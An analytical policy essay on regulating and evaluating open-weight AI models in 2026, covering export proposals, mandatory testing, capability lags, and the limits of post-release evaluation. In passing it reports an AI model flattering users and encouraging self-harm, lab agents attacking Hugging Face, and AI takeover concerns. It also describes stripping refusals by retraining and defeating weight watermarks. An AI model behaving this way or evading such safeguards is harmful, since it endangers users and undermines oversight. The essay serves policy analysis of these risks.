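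Some developers have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. The proposal may have contributed, but it would not have stopped Alibaba from publishing if the automatic licence worked as promised. Alibaba could also have had commercial reasons. Meta kept Muse Spark closed at first without any such law.

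Ding and Anderson also report CrowdStrike's October finding that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The Chinese draft would not affect the copies the hackers used, because those weights were already public.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

K3's release prompted talk in Washington of restricting Chinese open models, and companies organised to oppose restrictions. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News counted more than 70 companies behind it, including Google and Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number at 235 by 2 August, with OpenAI among the later signers. Many signatories would benefit commercially from open models, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them.

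Nvidia's copy of the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* concedes that weights are "beyond the original developer's control" after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its best argument is that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use to simulate and respond to attacks. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in is a good example.

Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had "never advocated" banning open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In his reply on Anthropic's website, he agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control, but he thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

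His case is strongest in biology. The Decoder summarises his argument that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while building defences would take years even in the best case. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, and having the attacker's tools may help it find that flaw first, but a hospital with the same biology model as an attacker would still have no vaccine. The letter's argument about defenders is therefore much stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. Even in cybersecurity, it depends on how fast people install fixes, and volunteer maintainers already had thousands of flaws left to fix.

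The programmer who blogs as antirez replied that open weights are the mildest of the serious AI risks. He expects the first serious incident to happen inside a leading lab while staff test a new model, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That is a good reason to regulate what closed developers do internally, but it doesn't make open weights safe. A lab that discovers such an incident can at least shut its own model down.

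Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a different reason not to rush into a ban. It argues that closed models are about six months ahead, so if closed developers learn to control their systems, they would have six months to warn of a dangerous open model and prepare for it. This argument is about AI systems trying to take over. It also assumes that the lead will last, but GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on browser exploits in less than five months.

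Just Security argued in August that ending American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would instead push universities, start-ups and governments towards Chinese models. This is a strong argument against banning only American models, but a weaker one against applying the same safety test to models from any country, provided that a government can enforce it.

### Proposals for mandatory testing

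One can oppose a ban on open models and still support regulating them. An August article in Tech Policy Press called a ban "a terrible idea" but rejected exempting open models from risk-reduction requirements. It argued that the law should require developers to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

The main argument for mandatory testing before release is that nobody can reverse the release. When CAISI and UK AISI tested K3, they had no power to make Moonshot wait and no agreed result that would have justified a delay. A law could supply both, but to be useful for open weights, it would also have to require tests on copies with their refusals removed and on copies testers had retrained.

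Opponents can reply that a good test result proves less than a law might suggest. OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss, for example, couldn't rule out a better attack. A strict regulator could also keep asking for more tests and never approve anything, which would hurt small developers most. To limit this, a law could require tests only for the most capable models and state in advance what result counts as failing. But choosing those models by training compute has drawbacks, as SB 53's threshold shows, and choosing them by ability requires some testing first.

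Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China's government would have to take part. If only the United States required tests, an American developer might withhold a dangerous model while a Chinese developer published an equivalent one. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. China's October draft lends this some support because it would also prohibit exporting methods for making pathogens more dangerous through gain-of-function changes.

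Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States would be better placed to negotiate with China if it had leading open-weight models of its own. Both governments would then accept limits on their own industries. If the rules applied only to Chinese models, Beijing could dismiss an American proposal as an attempt to weaken a competitor.

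Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery, so developers would have a financial reason to seek a demanding test before publishing. A company that didn't want the money could still publish without one, so the scheme would not replace a legal requirement. It would also increase the supply of capable open models, and before paying for them the government would have to be fairly sure that they would still meet its safety standard after retraining.

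## What testing can still accomplish after release

Test results can inform many later decisions about a published model, although no law can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

| What a test can do | Who can act on it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Warn defenders how long they have | Security teams, national cyber agencies | How fast to patch, and what to fix first |
| Correct a developer's claims | Buyers, policymakers | How far to trust the developer's figures |
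| Guide distribution and purchase | Hosting companies, model hubs, customers | Whether to offer or use a model, and with what safeguards |
| Set a baseline | Developers of similar models | Whether another release would add much risk |
| Expose weaknesses | The same developer | What to change in its next model |
| Show which safeguards last | Developers, researchers | Which protections to invest in |
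| Help explain an incident | Investigators | Which model an attacker used, and what it could have done |

There is good evidence that somebody acted on a test result for baselines, some for safeguards, and little or none for the other uses.

### Warning defenders

UK AISI describes the capability lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before similar skills become available without the same safeguards. In July 2026 it put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a security team that applied this estimate would have expected an open equivalent between early August and early November. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, and the model roughly matched Mythos Preview at building browser attacks. A team that planned for the early end of the range would have been about right, though partly by luck,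 because UK AISI had cautioned that its estimate might not hold for a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

No organisation appears to have said publicly that it patched faster because of the estimate. Companies rarely explain such decisions, so some may have done so without announcing it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had urged organisations to strengthen their basic security and use AI in their defences before the study came out, and UK AISI wrote only that its findings underscored this advice.

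### Checking claims and choosing models

Outsiders can check claims about an open-weight model unusually well, because published weights stay fixed and everyone can test the same file. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) points out that a provider can change a closed model without documenting it, after which nobody can repeat an earlier study.

CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, while DeepSeek's own results had implied a gap of about two months. DeepSeek does not appear to have withdrawn or revised its figures. The closest thing to a correction in any of these cases is the peer-reviewed paper on R1, which added safety results almost eight months after the model's release. The journal's reviewers may have prompted the addition, and Tse and colleagues cite the paper's peer review as good practice.

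These tests can help buyers compare costs. UK AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of tasks that both solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. In another pair, V4 Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so a company checking its own software could run V4 Pro about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, and so could an attacker.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in, but there is no sign that it chose the model because of a published evaluation. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came out only on 17 July. No hub or hosting company appears to have removed or restricted a model because of a government test, either. Scale is part of the difficulty. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that hubs such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify the models that break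 their rules.

### Influencing the next release

OpenAI is the clearest example of a developer acting on tests of published models. Before releasing gpt-oss, it ran its biology tests on three rival open-weight models, and the results helped persuade it that gpt-oss would add little to what those models could already do. UK AISI and CAISI also compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, but no one is known to have based a decision on that comparison.

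Tse and colleagues also recommend basing the amount of testing on how a new model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive evaluation, outside audits and continued monitoring. One that matches them would get standard tests, and one well below them would get lighter checks. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but like Meta's 2025 rules, it could miss a model that is dangerous despite being well below the frontier.

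Test results can have a more immediate effect on a closed model than on an open-weight one. Casper and colleagues cite an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. A correction to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it.

A developer's next model is easier to improve than one already released. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 with new safeguards four weeks after CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 would help build exploits, and Moonshot filtered K3.1 Pro's training data about three months after the government test of K3. Neither company appears to have credited these tests for the changes, and Z.ai could have noticed GLM-5.3's growing abilities without CAISI's help.

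The evidence that tests influence the choice of safeguards is slightly better. Tse and colleagues rank filtering hazardous material out of the training data among the most durable defences, citing the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, in which researchers tried to retrain filtered models. Some of Tse's co-authors work at Z.ai, so at least some staff at a near-frontier developer know about these results. It isn't known whether Z.ai has since filtered a model's training data this way.

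### After an incident

Suppose investigators seize a computer after an attack on a hospital and find an unlabelled model on it. They would want to know where the model came from and whether it could have done what the attacker did. Statistical tests can estimate whether two models were trained independently, which would help the investigators match the seized model to a known original. If they found a match, published test results for the original would give them a first idea of the seized model's abilities. They could also run the seized model on any prompts they recovered.

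Developers can try to make a released model easier to trace by building a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into its weights. Casper and colleagues report that compressing a model, merging it with another or training it further can make current watermarks undetectable. An attacker who wants to hide a model's origin would have good reason to try all three.

CrowdStrike's report that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries suggests that investigators could benefit from published evaluations when working out what happened in an attack. However, there seems to be no public case in which an evaluation has helped them do this.

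### What evaluators can learn from the weights

With the weights, evaluators can remove a model's refusals, retrain it and examine its internal workings, which people outside the developer usually cannot do through an interface. Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and that tampering with the weights gives a tighter upper bound. A tampering test does not give a true upper bound, because a better attack may exist, but it comes much closer than ordinary tests to showing what an attacker could achieve.

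Evaluators can also run the model on their own machines, which keeps their questions secret. CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's Max Fenkell explains that the company kept the data private so that models could not have seen it.

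Nobody can tell from a model's weights how people use it. As of 6 September, *GLM-5.3* listed 410,074 downloads over the previous month, 37 compressed versions and 3 fine-tuned ones. The download count doesn't measure how many people ran the model or what they asked it to do, and the listed versions don't include modified copies that people keep private.

Evaluators can also miss a danger they have no plan to look for. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, CAISI's agreements with the major developers cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre found no apparent plans to measure systematically how leading models respond to requests for help with a terrorist attack. An attack with a vehicle or a home-made bomb could fall outside all three subjects.

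### Why results expire

Most published results don't cover retrained copies. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests. Thinking Machines has since reported tests of modified copies of Inkling. Government evaluators haven't supplied the missing results. NIST notes that CAISI's jailbreaking tests of GLM-5.2 relied on prompts. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models it tested.

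Thoroughly testing a safeguard against fine-tuning is expensive because even a simple attack involves choices about the data, the number of training steps and how much each step changes the weights. A safeguard can survive one combination of these choices and fail against another, and nobody yet knows which combinations an evaluator can safely skip.

Test results can go out of date quickly. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 just 37 days after CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2. By Z.ai's account, the two share a base model, the version before later stages of training, yet GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on building browser attacks. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests agents on long command-line tasks, the score rose from 4.6 to 28.3.

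CAISI's measurements of GLM-5.2 are still correct. The model file has not changed, so anyone who repeats the tests should get about the same scores. But it is no longer safe to assume that those scores show roughly how much a skilled team could get out of the underlying model. Someone reading the assessment in July might have expected GLM-5.2's weakness at building exploits to last a year or so, but it lasted only about a month.

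Most attackers could not repeat Z.ai's training. If Z.ai started from the base model or another private version, repeating it with only GLM-5.2's published weights would be even harder. But evaluators can't rule out that some capable team has the means, and an evaluation completed in July could not have included training methods that Z.ai was still developing.

Comparisons between models go out of date even if nobody modifies the model that was tested. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release on 16 June. Moonshot published K3's weights 41 days later. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry now ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models on hacking. He estimates that open models lag by more than CAISI's four months, so the current figure is uncertain as well as temporary.

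A model can also change while keeping the same name. Z.ai's comparison table includes a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro labelled "0813", apparently from 13 August. A buyer who looks up "V4 Pro" will find CAISI's results for the April version, which may not apply to the newer one.

### Retesting models and tracking copies

Tse and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts of a model whenever they make a material change to its training data, later training, architecture, tools or release method. GLM-5.3 would clearly have needed retesting under this rule. The rule works less well for changes that other people make, such as a new hacking tool that improves the results of every existing model.

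Evaluators could catch more of these changes by testing at fixed intervals. A government institute could retest GLM-5.2 and its most popular modified copies every three months, using the best public tools. UK AISI says it will keep evaluating leading open-weight models, but that mostly means new ones. No institute appears to have committed to retesting old models on a schedule, though putting new releases first may be reasonable when staff are limited.

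Tracking the copies is harder. In principle, a hub could work out which models descend from which by comparing their weights. Checking every pair among the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs found would take about 76 million comparisons, or about 1.2 million if the hub compared each repository with only 100 well-known originals. Casper and colleagues warn that existing methods don't handle models merged from several parents and may fail if someone deliberately hides a model's origin.

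A hub can usefully test models without a complete record of which ones derive from which. Ten models accounted for about 47% of the downloads of uncensored models that Lin and colleagues studied, so testing a short list of popular copies would cover much of the use. It would miss the rare copy that a skilled group had trained for one dangerous purpose, which may be the one that matters most.

### Sharing incident reports

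Developers of closed models can see some misuse, which may suggest how people are misusing open ones. If Anthropic bans several accounts for trying a new kind of attack, other developers and evaluators could test whether open-weight models would help with it. Tse and colleagues recommend using such signals, along with shared systems for early warning and incident response.

Someone would have to run these reporting systems, and companies may not want to report failures that embarrass them. The question of who is responsible when a third party modifies a published model and causes harm is also unsettled, and a developer that fears liability might avoid learning about such cases.

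Predictions made in advance would help people learn more from the incidents that come to light. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may happen and examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to it. If a real incident contradicts the predictions, evaluators should probably reconsider which threats they test for.

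### Deciding in advance how to respond

A test result is much more useful if somebody has already agreed what to do about it. Zhang observes that government bodies recognise restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to do so. After a release, the response has to come mainly from defenders. The thresholds below are invented, but they show what such an agreement might look like:

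| Test result | Who responds | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| A model builds complete browser attacks in more than 5% of attempts | Cyber agencies, software companies | Shorten the deadline for installing updates from 14 days to 3 |
| A model completes a simulated network attack in at least half its runs | Hospitals, utilities | Disconnect systems that they can't update |
| A retrained model gives novices real help with a known pathogen | Companies that sell DNA | Screen more orders by hand |

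Waiting for an open-weight model to cross these lines would be a mistake. A response tied to CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 would have started 20 days after the weights came out, when CAISI published it. Governments could instead tie the response to the best closed model. Mythos Preview would have set off the browser response in April, 143 days before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Open models would sometimes arrive later than defenders expected, but faster updates would protect them against other attackers in the meantime.

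According to the Combating Terrorism Center, a US executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to develop a classified process for testing cyber capabilities and to set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It also called for a voluntary review of models before release. The government could also help defenders decide when to prepare by telling them when a model meets such a threshold.

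Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes combining clear thresholds for open releases with stronger safeguards and a more resilient society. The three depend on each other, because a threshold that suits a well-defended country may be too high for a less well-defended one.

### Does publishing results advertise dangerous models?

An evaluator who reports that a model is good at hacking and rarely refuses is, in effect, telling criminals which model to use. UK AISI's figures also show which model is cheapest. Since nobody can withdraw the weights, it may seem better to keep such results private.

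The objection that published evaluations help criminals choose models is fairly weak for hacking. Developers already advertise their models' skills, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's exploit-building score on the model card. A criminal can find out how often a model refuses by trying it for an afternoon. Most hospitals and small companies lack the time and expertise to run comparable tests, so they gain more from a published result than a capable attacker does. There is no good evidence on whether published evaluations have changed which models criminals use.

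Classifying every result would also keep companies from using the results to decide which model to trust with their customers' data, even if a cyber agency could still use them. Evaluators can usually publish the general finding and leave out the prompts, training data and settings that would help someone repeat the most dangerous part.

The objection to publishing test results is much stronger in biology, where vaccines and other defences take far longer to produce than a software update. Suppose evaluators discovered that cheap retraining made a popular open-weight model useful to a novice trying to make a pathogen. Few attackers might already know this, and announcing it could prompt others to try. The evaluators would do better to tell governments and companies that sell DNA first, and to publish only after those companies had tightened their checks. They could not wait indefinitely,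 because anyone else with the weights could make the same discovery.
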